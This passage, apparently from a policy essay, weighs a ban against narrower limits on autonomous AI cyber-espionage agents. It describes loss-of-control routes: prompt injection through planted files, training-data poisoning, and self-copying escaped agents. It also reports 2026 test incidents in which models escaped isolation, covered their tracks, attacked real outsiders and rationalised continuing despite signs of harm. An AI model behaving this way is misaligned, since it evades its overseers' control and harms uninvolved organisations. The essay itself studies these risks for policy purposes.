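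Cyber espionage looks most like autonomous weapons. An exemption for spying would be as hard to check as the one for defensive work on microbes, and the major powers would lose far more by giving up spying agents than they did by giving up nuclear excavation. So the conclusion that states will refuse an outright ban is probably right for now, because the agents are valuable and hard to tell apart. The legitimacy of spying adds little to that explanation.

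A ban on unsupervised agents alone would resemble the nuclear case more closely, because spies would have a decent substitute in agents that wait for a person's approval. That could change. Armies want autonomous weapons because an enemy can jam the radio link to an operator, and spies may similarly come to need unsupervised agents if defenders get much faster. Spies would then lose much more under the ban, because supervised agents would no longer be a good substitute.

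The value of a technology can also fall. In the 1960s serious engineers expected to reshape harbours and rivers with nuclear explosions, and they learned otherwise by trying. Autonomous agents might also disappoint their owners, for instance by fabricating intelligence or getting caught too often. But their abilities have been improving very quickly, so it would be unwise to count on this. Five cases are also too few to establish a rule, and it is easy in hindsight to assume that governments lost little by giving something up because they gave it up. In 1989 American officials thought a small chemical arsenal was still worth keeping.

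*Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* adds that a ban would not restrain rogue states and criminals, the actors most willing to take risks. The ban on chemical weapons has the same limitation. In March 1995 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released sarin on the Tokyo subway and killed more than a dozen people. Governments went ahead with the Chemical Weapons Convention, which requires each member to make chemical weapons a crime at home, so police can arrest someone for making sarin before anyone releases it. Breaking into other people's computers is already a crime almost everywhere, so a ban on agents would add to existing law only where it let police act against people who had built one but not yet used it.

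## Does the risk of losing control justify a ban anyway?

The legitimate-purpose argument assumes that an agent a government builds for spying will spy as intended, but the government may lose control of it. Operators lose control of an agent when they can no longer direct, change or stop it, and from then on their reasons for building it have no bearing on what it does. Someone who takes this danger seriously can accept that espionage is legitimate and still want to ban the tool.

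Governments have accepted similar reasoning before. In 1978 Janet Parker, a photographer at Birmingham University's medical school, died of smallpox after the virus apparently escaped from a laboratory there. That laboratory and the others around the world that held the virus had legitimate purposes, but over the next few years they destroyed their stocks or handed them over, until only two laboratories, one American and one Soviet, officially kept any.

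Cyber agents raise the same problem because the owner gets the intelligence, while an escaped agent could harm anyone with a computer. Suppose, for illustration, that each unsupervised deployment has a one in a thousand chance of producing an agent that nobody can stop. A government that runs 50 deployments a year faces an annual risk of about 5%, which it might accept for good intelligence on a hostile neighbour. If twenty governments do the same, the chance of at least one escape is about 63% a year. Each government may have decided sensibly for itself, but all of them would be better off with a rule that stopped everyone.

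Nobody knows how likely operators are to lose control of an autonomous cyber weapon. The case for a ban depends on that likelihood and on how much damage would follow.

### How operators could lose control

One way to lose control of an agent, according to Ee and colleagues, is misalignment, in which the agent pursues something other than what its operators want. This can happen because training rewards an imperfect stand-in for the real goal, or because the goal drifts during a long operation. In their example, an agent sent to disrupt a foreign military network spreads into civilian systems and shuts down hospitals. They also cite a real accident in 2025, when a programming agent made by Replit deleted a business's code without permission and then tried to hide it.

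An adversary may also take control of the agent. A spying agent reads its targets' files, and the targets can plant text there that the agent mistakes for instructions. Stuxnet was not vulnerable to this, because it did not take instructions from what it read. Targets might also corrupt the agent's memory, or break into the channel that carries its orders and turn it against its owner. Tampering can start as early as training, since corrupting as little as 0.1% of a model's training data can significantly change its behaviour.

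Even if each agent works correctly, several agents in overlapping networks might together cause outages that none of their operators intended. Ee and colleagues compare this to the "flash crash" of May 2010, when automated trading helped drive American share prices down by about 9% before they recovered most of the loss within the hour. An agency that used agents to run many more campaigns would also face many more of these interactions.

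Happe and colleagues explain why ordinary precautions may not be enough. Security testers already use some tools with unpredictable effects. A network scanner can crash delicate equipment in a power plant, for example, but few people can get into the plant, and testers work under written rules about what they may touch. One weak limit is tolerable while the others hold, but with agents they all weaken together. An agent's choices are also hard to predict or to explain afterwards, so a safety review can't list everything it might do.

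### Why spying leaves the least room for oversight

The obvious way to keep control of an agent is to watch it and step in when something goes wrong. Ee and colleagues expect operators to give this up in secret deployments, because any contact could expose the agent and reveal who sent it. A spying agent may have to hide for years, while one used in a wartime attack may need to hide only until the attack. Espionage, the purpose that other states tolerate most, therefore leaves operators with the least oversight.

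Ee and colleagues suggest building the oversight into the agent. A second, simpler agent could travel with the first, check it for signs of tampering or odd behaviour, and destroy it if it finds any. The owner could also keep a kill switch, such as a trigger that only the owner knows. But the switch has to work for the owner and never for the enemy, and the owner has to deliver the trigger without revealing itself. The agent's training also works against the switch, because a good spying agent avoids being shut down. Ee and colleagues recommend automatic shutdowns that err on the side of ending the operation, even though this would waste some successful break-ins.

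They admit that most of these safeguards are immature or untested. They also write that if states can't meet the safety standards, the prospect of catastrophic damage "likely renders HACCA deployment unjustifiable in high-risk use cases". Since nobody can yet show that the safeguards work, this amounts to a temporary ban on high-risk uses, even though they predict that states will refuse a permanent ban on all uses. Their examples of high risk are mostly attacks on infrastructure and nuclear command systems, so a government could argue that the condition doesn't cover its spying agents, though that would be a generous reading for an agent that nobody could contact or switch off.

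The law of armed conflict forbids indiscriminate attacks, including attacks whose effects the attacker cannot limit. Ee and colleagues suggest that some HACCA operations may be inherently indiscriminate if the risk of losing control is high enough, because an agent that may stop following instructions may also ignore an instruction to spare civilians. Such attacks would be illegal whatever their purpose, even without a new treaty. But each government would estimate the risk of losing control of its own agents, and the rule would not apply to peacetime spying.

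### Could an escaped agent survive?

In *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, Timothy Dubber and Seth Lazar of the Australian National University argue that an escaped cyber agent could cause a catastrophe. They regard a drone's escape as closer to an industrial accident, because the drone soon runs out of fuel or ammunition. Software needs neither, and it can copy itself. An agent could split its model into pieces and store spare copies of each piece on machines in many countries. If defenders removed some pieces, the spare copies could replace them, and defenders could never be sure they had found them all.

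This would not require superintelligence. Dubber and Lazar think that AI tools could already handle nearly every stage of an attack in 2025, and that the remaining work was mostly to combine them reliably. They expect states to aim such agents at electricity, fuel and water, because threatening to cut these off is a powerful way to coerce an enemy. Smaller states might want a "cyber dead hand", an agent that would retaliate by itself if an attack destroyed the government or cut it off from the internet. Competition would push states to deploy agents before testing them properly.

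Dubber and Lazar argue that a powerful model's size would not necessarily stop it spreading undetected, because thieves have moved hundreds of gigabytes out of large organisations before anyone noticed. They accept that a model scattered across distant machines would run slowly, but consider this an engineering problem that a well-funded state could solve within a few years.

Ee and colleagues are less worried about early agents. An escaped agent would have to buy or steal computing power, keep its goals as it changed, and resist its owner's attempts to reprogram it or shut it down. Even if some agents managed this, police and security companies might keep their numbers down, as they do with cybercriminals, so that the agents remained "roaches of the internet". The danger would grow if agents found a cheap way to improve themselves, or if a weak or hostile government sheltered them in return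 for money. Ee and colleagues call these scenarios highly speculative, but warn that there might be little time between the first agent that can support itself and one that is hard to remove.

Dubber and Lazar's infrastructure weapon also differs from the agents in the Chinese and Russian campaigns of 2025 and 2026, which stole information. An escaped spying agent would start with a less destructive aim than an escaped dead hand. This counts in favour of the legitimate-purpose argument, but a spying agent could still use harmful methods. An agent told only to keep collecting documents would need computers and money, and might steal both.

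Dubber and Lazar greatly fear these agents but reject a ban, partly because they think it would be hard to verify and would not restrain criminals or rogue states. They add that a ban could make defenders complacent and divert money from countermeasures. They would rather have governments keep agents away from proxy groups, study how to detect and disable hostile agents, and make sure utilities can run by hand when their computers fail.

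These are sensible measures, but a government could adopt all of them and still support a ban. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows research on protection, and its members make gas masks. The point about criminals and rogue states is stronger, but those who make it also expect ordinary states to build the most dangerous agents, for ordinary strategic reasons. A ban that restrained even a few large armed forces would therefore remove some of the risk they describe.

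### Agents that got out of their tests in 2026

Much of this was theoretical until the summer of 2026, when several AI companies found that their models had broken into real organisations during hacking tests.

OpenAI reports that its models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, in July. OpenAI was testing them in an isolated environment with some safeguards switched off. In May, agents had begun leaving messages for one another in Artifactory, a program that stores software packages for OpenAI's researchers, and in early July they compromised it and caused an outage. They then used a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory to get out of the isolated environment and reach the internet. An unreleased research model carried out most of this activity. OpenAI concluded that the agents were trying to solve the test, and that training that rewards persistence can make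 such behaviour worse. In the opinion article *U.S.-China AI Security Talks Need Shared Rules Not Grievances* (2026), Imran Khalid puts the number of agents at nearly 700 and says they covered their tracks.

The disclosure led Anthropic to search about 141,000 records of its own tests. It found three incidents in July and a fourth in August, which the first search had missed. It then searched roughly 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. The table summarises the four cases from Anthropic's September assessment.

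| Model | What it did | How it treated signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package in a public software library. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database | Kept describing its surroundings as a simulation |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a company with a name like its fictional target's, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records | Identified the company as real but assumed that it was part of the exercise |
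| Unreleased research model | Broke into accounts belonging to unrelated outsiders | Concluded that it was inside a copy of the whole internet, then stopped when it realised its mistake |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outsiders' systems after failing to abort its task | Anthropic has not yet studied this in depth |

The same partner built all four exercises. Xinhua's *Anthropic discloses real-world cyber evaluation incidents involving AI models* (2026) identifies it as the security firm Irregular and says a misunderstanding left internet access on. The instructions said the models had no internet access, and none specified which systems were off limits. Two of the first three victims did not notice the intrusions until Anthropic told them. In July Anthropic said it had found no evidence of lasting harm or stolen sensitive information, which seems a little inconsistent with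 the bulk download of user data.

Anthropic at first treated the incidents mainly as operational failures. By September it had also identified two faults in the models. The models tended to interpret evidence in whatever way let them continue, and they were willing to do harm to finish a narrow task. To test this, Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original record and changed the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to mention possible harm but hardly changed what it did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The research model had originally stopped on its own, but in most reruns it kept attacking.

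Training probably contributed to the incidents. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 practice environments that it could cheat in. In simulations, the model broke out of its environment and attacked outsiders. Anthropic's released models did not behave as badly in the same simulations, and the company does not think that cheating in training was the only cause.

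Meta and Google also confirmed intrusions by their own models, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and The Indian Express' *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026).

### Would a government's agents do the same?

An intelligence agency would send its AI agents after real targets on purpose, so it would not have to worry that they mistook the internet for a simulation. But it would have to worry that they would repeat Opus 4.7's mistake and attack the wrong organisation because its name was similar to the target's. A government could break into the network of a hospital in a neutral country that way.

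Better instructions would help. When Anthropic added clues that the attack was unauthorised, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, newer models took severely harmful action about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. Still, 30% would alarm any official approving an operation. The tests may exaggerate the danger, because developers run hacking exercises thousands of times and some have no permitted solution, which encourages a model to look for a forbidden one. But real networks can also lack an easy way in, and agents used for spying need persistence too.

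In other respects a secret programme would probably be worse. Anthropic had complete records of what its models did, and its first search still missed an incident. An agency whose implant sends back data once a month would have far fewer records to search. Its victims would also be less likely to find out, because the agency would not notify them.

Anthropic tested whether its monitors would have caught the incidents, which bears on the idea of sending a second agent to watch the first. A monitor that reviews a model's written reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case because, based on that reasoning, it judged the environment to be simulated. New monitors that block dangerous actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour. A second agent inside an implant would have to work more like these, and its operators would rarely be there to correct it.

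None of Anthropic's four cases was a permanent loss of control. Each involved a single copy of a model that kept to its assigned task and did not try to hide what it had done. Anthropic could have ended any of the runs if it had known it needed to. The Hugging Face intrusion was more serious, because many agents cooperated and broke out of an environment meant to hold them. Together, the incidents are good evidence that capable developers can fail to notice what their agents are doing, but weak evidence that an agent could support itself on other people's computers for months, which is what Dubber and Lazar fear most.

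### Calls for red lines

Some AI scientists had asked for a prohibition before any of this happened. In March 2024 a group of Western and Chinese researchers, including the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, met in Beijing and proposed several red lines for AI development. One was that no AI system should be able to autonomously carry out cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or comparable harm. Another was that no system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval.

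The Global Call for AI Red Lines followed in September 2025, during the UN General Assembly. More than 200 public figures signed it, including Nobel laureates and former heads of state. They argued that some advanced systems had already behaved deceptively, that people were still giving them more freedom to act, and that meaningful human control would become harder to maintain. They wanted governments to agree on clear, verifiable and enforceable red lines by the end of 2026. With less than a month to go, governments have not done so.

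The organisers' list of possible red lines includes the uncontrolled release of hacking agents that could disrupt critical infrastructure, systems that copy themselves without authorisation, and systems that people could not shut down immediately after losing control. The first red line is much narrower than an outright ban, because a government could agree to it and still keep agents for spying, provided that it controlled them.

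The Beijing proposal is broader because it limits what a system is able to do, even if its owner means well. It is also much harder to apply now than in 2024, because models that can take over a simulated company network by themselves may already violate it, and the same models write ordinary software for millions of people.

Supporters of a ban can add that governments could lift it if unsupervised agents turned out to be safe, whereas if governments allow the agents and one escapes, they may not be able to get it back. This is a strong reason for caution, though delay can also do permanent harm. For example, a government that gave up its best spying tool might miss the warning of an invasion.

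### Do states share an interest in control?

Defenders of these agents can reply that no government wants to lose control of its own weapons. An escaped agent could expose its owner's secrets, attack the owner's allies or start a crisis the owner did not choose. If all states already want to prevent this, they could agree on a rule about control without banning the agents.

The US and the Soviet Union did something similar in 1971. Each promised to maintain and improve its safeguards against the accidental or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, and to tell the other at once about an accident that could lead to war. Neither gave up any warheads, and the agreement did not need inspectors because each side had good reasons of its own to keep the promise.

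Khalid suggests that the US and China should take a similar approach to AI agents. In an article written before their September 2026 talks on AI security, he argued that they should agree on which civilian infrastructure is off limits and what each should do when an autonomous system "does something neither government ordered". He considered it unrealistic to ask China to give up capabilities that the US was preparing to use.

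Governments share an interest in keeping control of autonomous cyber weapons, but it is weaker than it sounds. Nuclear safeguards take little military power away from the superpowers, whereas a spying agency loses secrecy whenever its autonomous agent reports home. The agency may accept a greater risk of the agent escaping than other countries would want, since much of the damage would fall on them. A government that wanted a cyber "dead hand", a system that retaliates automatically if its leaders are killed, would be giving up control deliberately.

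Operators can also lose control of an agent despite wanting to keep it. OpenAI and Anthropic had strong reasons to keep their models inside the tests, but OpenAI's isolation failed because of one previously unknown flaw, and Anthropic's failed because someone got a setting wrong. A promise to keep agents under control would do little unless states also agreed on what their operators must be able to do, such as stop an agent within a set time.

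The danger depends on where the agent's model runs. An agent that runs in its owner's data centre stops when the owner cuts the power, though it may do harm first. One that carries its own model into foreign networks may keep running. The risk of losing control is a good reason to prohibit the second kind until its owner can show that it will stop on command, but a much weaker reason to prohibit the first. Unfortunately, the second kind is also the one spies would most want for isolated and closely watched networks.

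## Which narrower limits could states accept?

States have already agreed to some limits on hacking. In 2015 a UN group of experts from 20 countries, including the US, Russia and China, settled on eleven voluntary norms for government behavior in cyberspace, and the General Assembly endorsed them by consensus that December. None of the norms mentions espionage, which probably helped all three governments agree. Lyu (2019) points out that China and the US are both tempting and vulnerable targets. That gives both a stake in rules against destructive attacks, though not a comparable stake in giving up espionage.

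### The UN norms

The norm on critical infrastructure covers hacking that breaks a state's obligations under international law and "intentionally damages critical infrastructure" or impairs its service to the public. A state that lawfully attacks a power station in wartime has therefore kept the norm. A state whose agent blacked out a city by mistake could argue the same, because it intended no damage. The gap for unintended damage mattered little in 2015, but it matters a good deal for agents that choose their own steps.

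Under other norms, states should not knowingly let others use their territory for unlawful hacking, and should try to stop malicious tools from spreading and report software flaws responsibly. States have no inspectors or penalties to enforce these norms. On 23 December 2015, the day the General Assembly endorsed them, hackers blacked out part of Ukraine. The US later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack, though Russia denies such accusations.

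The UN talks broke down in 2017 over how international law applies to hacking, then continued in two rival groups, one proposed by the US and one by Russia. In July 2025 all UN members agreed to replace these groups with a permanent forum, the Global Mechanism, which was due to start work in 2026. It decides by consensus, so Russia or the US can block any decision, as they did in the talks on autonomous weapons. But it could still spell out how existing norms apply to autonomous agents without a new treaty.

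### Russia's proposed treaty

Russia has wanted a binding agreement for much longer, and brought the subject to the General Assembly in 1998. In June 2009 the *New York Times* reported that Russia favoured a treaty, modelled on the one for chemical weapons, that would forbid states to hide code in each other's computers for use in a later war. This ban on pre-positioning remains one of the few that a major power has proposed. In 2011 Russia, China and two Central Asian states sent the UN a draft code of conduct that included a pledge not to spread "information weapons". In 2023 Russia and four allies submitted the outline of a full convention.

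Western governments objected that Russia wanted to control speech as well as hacking. The 2011 code asked states to help curb information that undermines other countries' political or social stability, which could include a newspaper article. Western governments also argued that existing international law already covered cyberspace, that nobody could verify a treaty, and that Russia was attacking the kind of infrastructure it proposed to protect. These are good objections, but the US also had the most to lose in 2009, when its hackers were probably the best in the world.

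Russia eventually got one treaty, the UN convention on cybercrime, which it first proposed and the General Assembly adopted in 2024. The convention helps police pursue hackers across borders, but Ee and colleagues note that it does not ban the development of autonomous hacking tools.

### Regulating commercial hacking tools

Britain and France took a different approach in February 2024, when they launched the Pall Mall Process to deal with the market that produced Pegasus. It brings together governments, companies and campaigners, and in April 2025 it produced a code of practice for states. More than twenty governments endorsed the code, including Greece and Hungary, which had both had spyware scandals. Israel, where NSO Group is based, did not endorse it.

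Under the code, governments may buy hacking tools for law enforcement and national security, but they should set legal conditions for using the tools, supervise the officials who use them, vet sellers, and control exports. One of the code's four principles is precision, meaning that a tool should not affect people its user did not intend to target. An agent that enters the wrong company's network violates this principle, whatever the purpose of the operation.

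This code is the clearest example of states regulating a hacking tool while openly defending its purpose. It is also a weak one, because it is voluntary and concerns a commercial market. It would do little to constrain an intelligence agency that builds its own agents.

### What the US and China discussed in 2026

The US and China, the two governments with the most to give up, began talking about AI and hacking in 2026. Early in September, a source told Reuters that the US had suggested asking American and Chinese AI companies to "police themselves" and share information to prevent AI-linked cyberattacks, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US, China to discuss AI safety risks, cooperation on cyberattacks*. The US was also worried that a future Chinese model could be as good at hacking as Anthropic's Mythos.

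Of all the ideas raised that autumn, this one came closest to affecting espionage. Anthropic policed itself this way when it closed the accounts of Chinese hackers using Claude to spy. For the arrangement to be mutual, a Chinese company would have to close accounts used by Chinese intelligence, and an American company those used by the National Security Agency. Neither government is likely to allow that. Chinese companies also release many of their best models with open weights, which no company can police.

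Later that month the US proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said (SecurityWeek, *US Proposes AI Incident Alert System in Talks With China, Bessent Says*, 2026). At their Washington summit, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to set up such a channel, sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, and hold a separate dialogue on AI in November (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). The US officially calls this the Super Intelligence Dialogue (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). China's statement on the summit was a single page with few details.

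Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) points out that neither side has explained how this would work. Voice of America reported that the agreement did not appear in any written statement after the talks.

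Neither government has announced any limit on spying as part of these contacts. The November understanding concerns military decisions and would be awkward to extend to espionage. The National Security Agency belongs to the US Defense Department, while China's Ministry of State Security is a civilian body, so a rule about military decisions might restrict American spies more than Chinese ones. The word "involved" is also weak, because it covers both a person who approves every break-in and one who starts an agent and checks on it a month later.

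The analyst Paul Triolo has suggested that the US-China dialogue could define red lines for AI-enabled cyber operations, but Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* argues that this is too much to expect from the next phase.

### Seven limits compared

Ee and colleagues reject a ban but call in Just Security for "guardrails short of prohibition". The table lists their main proposals and some related ones, with an assessment of whether spies could accept each one and whether anyone would notice a breach.

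| Limit | Effect on espionage | Effect on counterproliferation | Could others see a breach? | Who would object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No autonomous attacks on power grids or hospitals | None | Small | Yes, once the power fails; not while an intruder waits | States that want to cut an enemy's power in wartime |
| No agents in nuclear command systems | Loses a few very valuable targets | Could bar sabotage of missile forces | Only if the victim finds the intruder | Agencies that watch rivals' nuclear forces |
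| No entering further networks without a person's approval | Small, except for isolated networks | Makes operations like Stuxnet harder | Yes, if the agent spreads widely and fast | Agencies that get in through software updates or USB sticks |
| Approval by a head of government | None, if limited to high-risk operations | None | No | Military commanders who want speed |
| Reporting of escaped agents | A report could expose an operation | The same | Sometimes, if a victim finds the agent first | Intelligence agencies |
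| Payment for damage | None, until something goes wrong | Makes sabotage more expensive | The damage, yes; its author may be disputed | States with the most agents |
| Controls on transfer and model access | None for states with their own agents | None for the same states | Only when a copy turns up | Exporters, and states without advanced models |

The rule against attacking infrastructure and the duty to pay for damage look the most promising, because they would hardly restrict spying and a breach leaves evidence. The approval rule would be the easiest to sign, partly because nobody could prove that a government had broken it.

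### Power grids and hospitals

Ee and colleagues word this limit in two ways. They ask states not to "deploy" autonomous agents against critical infrastructure and civilian targets, and elsewhere ask them to affirm that existing norms against attacking such targets apply to agents. The difference matters a great deal for espionage. In June 2021 President Biden gave President Putin a list of 16 sectors that he wanted Russian hackers to leave alone. The US government's list of 16 critical sectors includes communications, information technology and government facilities, where foreign spies do much of their work. A foreign ministry is also a civilian target. A rule against deploying agents against all these targets would come close to banning agents for espionage, so states would accept only a rule against attacks.

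That wording would still allow pre-positioning, even in every electricity company in a rival country. In *Cyberwar's New Frontier* (*Foreign Affairs*, 2026), Brianna Rosen and Jam Kraprayoon of IAPS warn of a very similar threat, in which agents could lie dormant across critical sectors for long periods and then delete enough data to halt much of an economy. They also argue that human hackers have always had to weigh the value of staying in a network against the risk of being found, which has restrained even aggressive states. If agents make it easier to stay, governments will probably pre-position more.

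A rule against entering the control systems at all would fix this. Russia proposed something close to it in 2009, but neither Russia nor its rivals have acted as if they wanted it. The US has accused Russia of breaking into American power companies, China has kept hackers in American infrastructure for years, and the US reportedly put code in Russia's grid. Each government may believe that its access deters the others. A promise to withdraw would also be hard to check, because the victim can't tell whether an intruder has left or is just better hidden.

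Governments also want to be able to cut an enemy's power in a war. After American forces seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026, President Trump hinted that American expertise had turned off the lights in Caracas. Just Security cites the operation as evidence of how useful hacking has become to armed forces. The US is therefore unlikely to accept a rule that protects power grids in wartime, though it might accept one for peacetime.

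Hospitals are an easier case, and states could probably promise to keep autonomous agents out of their networks altogether. The law of armed conflict already gives hospitals special protection, and no government thinks threatening them is a respectable way to deter anyone. Spies would lose a little intelligence, because they sometimes want medical records. In 2018 hackers copied the data of about 1.5 million patients in Singapore and repeatedly looked for the prime minister's prescriptions.

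A limit based on the UN norm against intentionally damaging critical infrastructure would work better if it dropped the word "intentionally", at least for autonomous agents. Otherwise a state could claim that any blackout its agent caused was an accident.

### Nuclear command systems

The case for keeping agents out of nuclear command systems is that if a government found a hostile one there, it might think the agent was about to disable its weapons, and it might have minutes to decide what to do.

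Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University, who take part in a long-running US–China dialogue, proposed limits shortly before the September summit. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) reports that Sisson wants only humans to be able to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command or important infrastructure. Jiang wants explicit red lines against autonomous attacks on nuclear command, and protection for energy, finance and healthcare. Neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals.

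Sisson's rule is less strict than the one Ee and colleagues want. She would allow a person to order the attack, and her rule need not affect spying. Ee and colleagues would keep agents out of nuclear networks entirely, because an agent that is only collecting information may look just like one preparing an attack. Their rule is safer, but intelligence agencies would have to give up more, since they want to know whether a rival is preparing to launch. Some of the satellites and radio links that carry nuclear orders also carry orders for conventional forces, so an agent sent to study an enemy's navy could enter a nuclear network without knowing it.

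The US and China could both gain from the strict version, since each would give up access to a few networks in return for more confidence in its own. But the rule could limit counterproliferation. If the US did sabotage North Korean missile tests, as the *New York Times* reported, it may have had to enter systems that a general rule would protect. An agreement between only the US and China would avoid that problem by leaving North Korea unprotected.

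Jiang also asks for a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two countries can't use the same words for different things. Engineers distinguish a person "in the loop", who makes the decision, from a person "on the loop", who watches a system act and can intervene. For agents that destroy physical equipment, Ee and colleagues ask for a person on the loop at all times. An agent in an isolated network could meet neither standard, so Stuxnet would have failed too.

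### Agents that spread by themselves

Requiring a person to approve each new network an agent enters would hinder most spies only slightly, but it would outlaw from the start the self-copying agents that *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* describes.

A victim can't see whether a person approved each target, but the number of victims and the speed of the spread would often be enough to show that nobody did. An officer who spent ten minutes on each target would need 375 eight-hour days to approve 18,000 networks, the number of customers that installed the SolarWinds back door. If an agent turned up in that many networks in one afternoon, its owner could hardly claim that people had considered each one. Outsiders couldn't tell whether people had approved the targets of an agent that reached only ten networks.

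The SolarWinds back door reached customers automatically through an ordinary software update. Under a strict rule, an agent delivered this way would be in breach as soon as the update went out. That seems right, because the US complained about the breadth of the SolarWinds compromise. But any agency that has found the method useful would object and want an exception for implants that do nothing until a person activates them, and that exception would permit another SolarWinds.

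### Approval from the top

Ee and colleagues suggest that high-risk operations should need approval from a president or minister, given after officials have written down the risks and shown that the safeguards work. Csernatoni and Pawlak want European governments to press for something similar. Stuxnet would probably have met such a requirement, since American presidents reportedly approved it.

The US has tried requiring presidential approval for cyber operations likely to have serious consequences, under a 2012 directive from President Obama. In 2018 President Trump replaced it with a classified directive that let the Defense Department approve more such operations itself. Officials had complained that the old process was too slow, and that complaint is stronger for an agent that works in minutes. A president could approve a whole programme in advance, but that would involve little judgement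 about any particular target.

A rule requiring a leader to sign a risk assessment would be useful within a state, even though other states couldn't tell whether the leader had signed. A minister who has to sign the assessment has a reason to read it and can't later blame an overeager agency.

### Reporting accidents and paying for them

An incident channel would let one government warn another that an agent had escaped, before the victim mistook the intrusion for an attack. Reporting is easy when a company is at fault. Reuters reported, in a story carried by The Jerusalem Post, that in spring 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents hijacked a German website and used it as a bulletin board for other agents. The US could have warned Germany without giving away any secrets.

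A government would find it much harder to report that its own spying agent had escaped, because it would have to admit to the spying. States faced a similar problem after Chernobyl in April 1986, which the Soviet Union acknowledged only after Swedish instruments detected the fallout. Within five months, states agreed on a convention that requires members to report accidents at reactors and other nuclear facilities if the radiation could cross a border. Reports of accidents with nuclear weapons are voluntary. A similar split might work for agents, with compulsory reports for companies and voluntary ones for intelligence agencies, though the compulsory rule would not cover the agents that are hardest to stop.

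Other governments would also have to believe the report, since a state that had attacked on purpose could use the channel to call the attack an accident. The report would be more convincing if it included something useful, such as a list of the affected networks or the trigger for the agent's kill switch. Sharing these details would reveal some of the operation's secrets, which a dishonest state would be less willing to give up.

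Such channels have a mixed record. The US and Russia set one up for cyber incidents in 2013, and in October 2016 the Obama administration used it to warn Russia about interference in the American election. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, whom AsiaOne cites, doubts the value of the US–China military hotline. Chinese officials refused to answer American calls about the surveillance balloon in February 2023, and she thinks China's system may take days to agree on a response. A delay that long could give an escaped agent time to do a lot of damage.

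Ee and colleagues also ask whether states should be strictly liable for high-risk operations, meaning they would pay for damage even if they had been careful. Space law already works this way for objects that fall to Earth. In January 1978 a Soviet satellite, Cosmos 954, broke up over northern Canada and scattered radioactive debris from its reactor. Canada claimed about C$6 million under a 1972 convention, and the Soviet Union paid C$3 million in 1981. Cosmos 954 was a spy satellite built to track American warships, and Canada received compensation without a ban on such satellites.

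Strict liability would suit autonomous agents quite well, because governments could keep them for any purpose and would have a financial reason to control them. But it would be harder to establish who owned an agent than who owned the Soviet satellite that fell on Canada. The payments could be enormous, and a government whose agent had wrecked a foreign port could deny owning it. Russia denied responsibility for NotPetya and has paid nothing for the damage.

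### Transfer and access to models

A transfer rule would let a state keep its own agents but not give them to other governments, criminals or armed groups. It would not restrict the state's own espionage or counterproliferation, and it would keep some dangerous tools away from less careful users. Violations would be hard to detect until a copy turned up in someone's network, and even then the state could say it had been stolen.

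Ee and colleagues focus more on the companies that supply the models. They want developers to protect model weights against theft by the best foreign intelligence services, check who their customers are, and cut off suspicious users quickly. Anthropic went further in April 2026, when it withheld Mythos Preview from the public and gave it to organisations that maintain important software so they could fix flaws before attackers found them. In June it gave access to about 150 more organisations in fifteen countries.

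A US government order that summer then showed how blunt such controls can be. It suspended foreigners' access to Anthropic's two strongest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, even for the company's own staff, and ended up cutting off every customer. The shutdown was temporary, and in November Anthropic made a successor, Fable 5.2, generally available and let organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research apply for Mythos 5.2 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

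The order showed that a government can cut off foreign access to a leading model almost overnight, which no cyber treaty has done. But it could not restrict open-weight models, and it was not an act of restraint, since the US gave up nothing itself. China argues that AI safety should not become a pretext for technological barriers, and it would surely see the order as an example. Csernatoni and Pawlak draw a similar lesson for Europe, which depends on American models and had no say in the decision.

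Countries without advanced models would have the strongest objection to any of these controls. The members of the African Union, which regard foreign intrusions into their networks as unlawful, would be agreeing to let a few governments keep agents for spying on them, while African governments could not buy their own. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty made a similarly unequal division acceptable partly by promising help with peaceful nuclear energy. The equivalent here would be access to models that find and fix security flaws, along the lines of what Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. This would appeal to a country with badly protected hospitals, but that country could also use the model to find flaws in a neighbouring state's networks.
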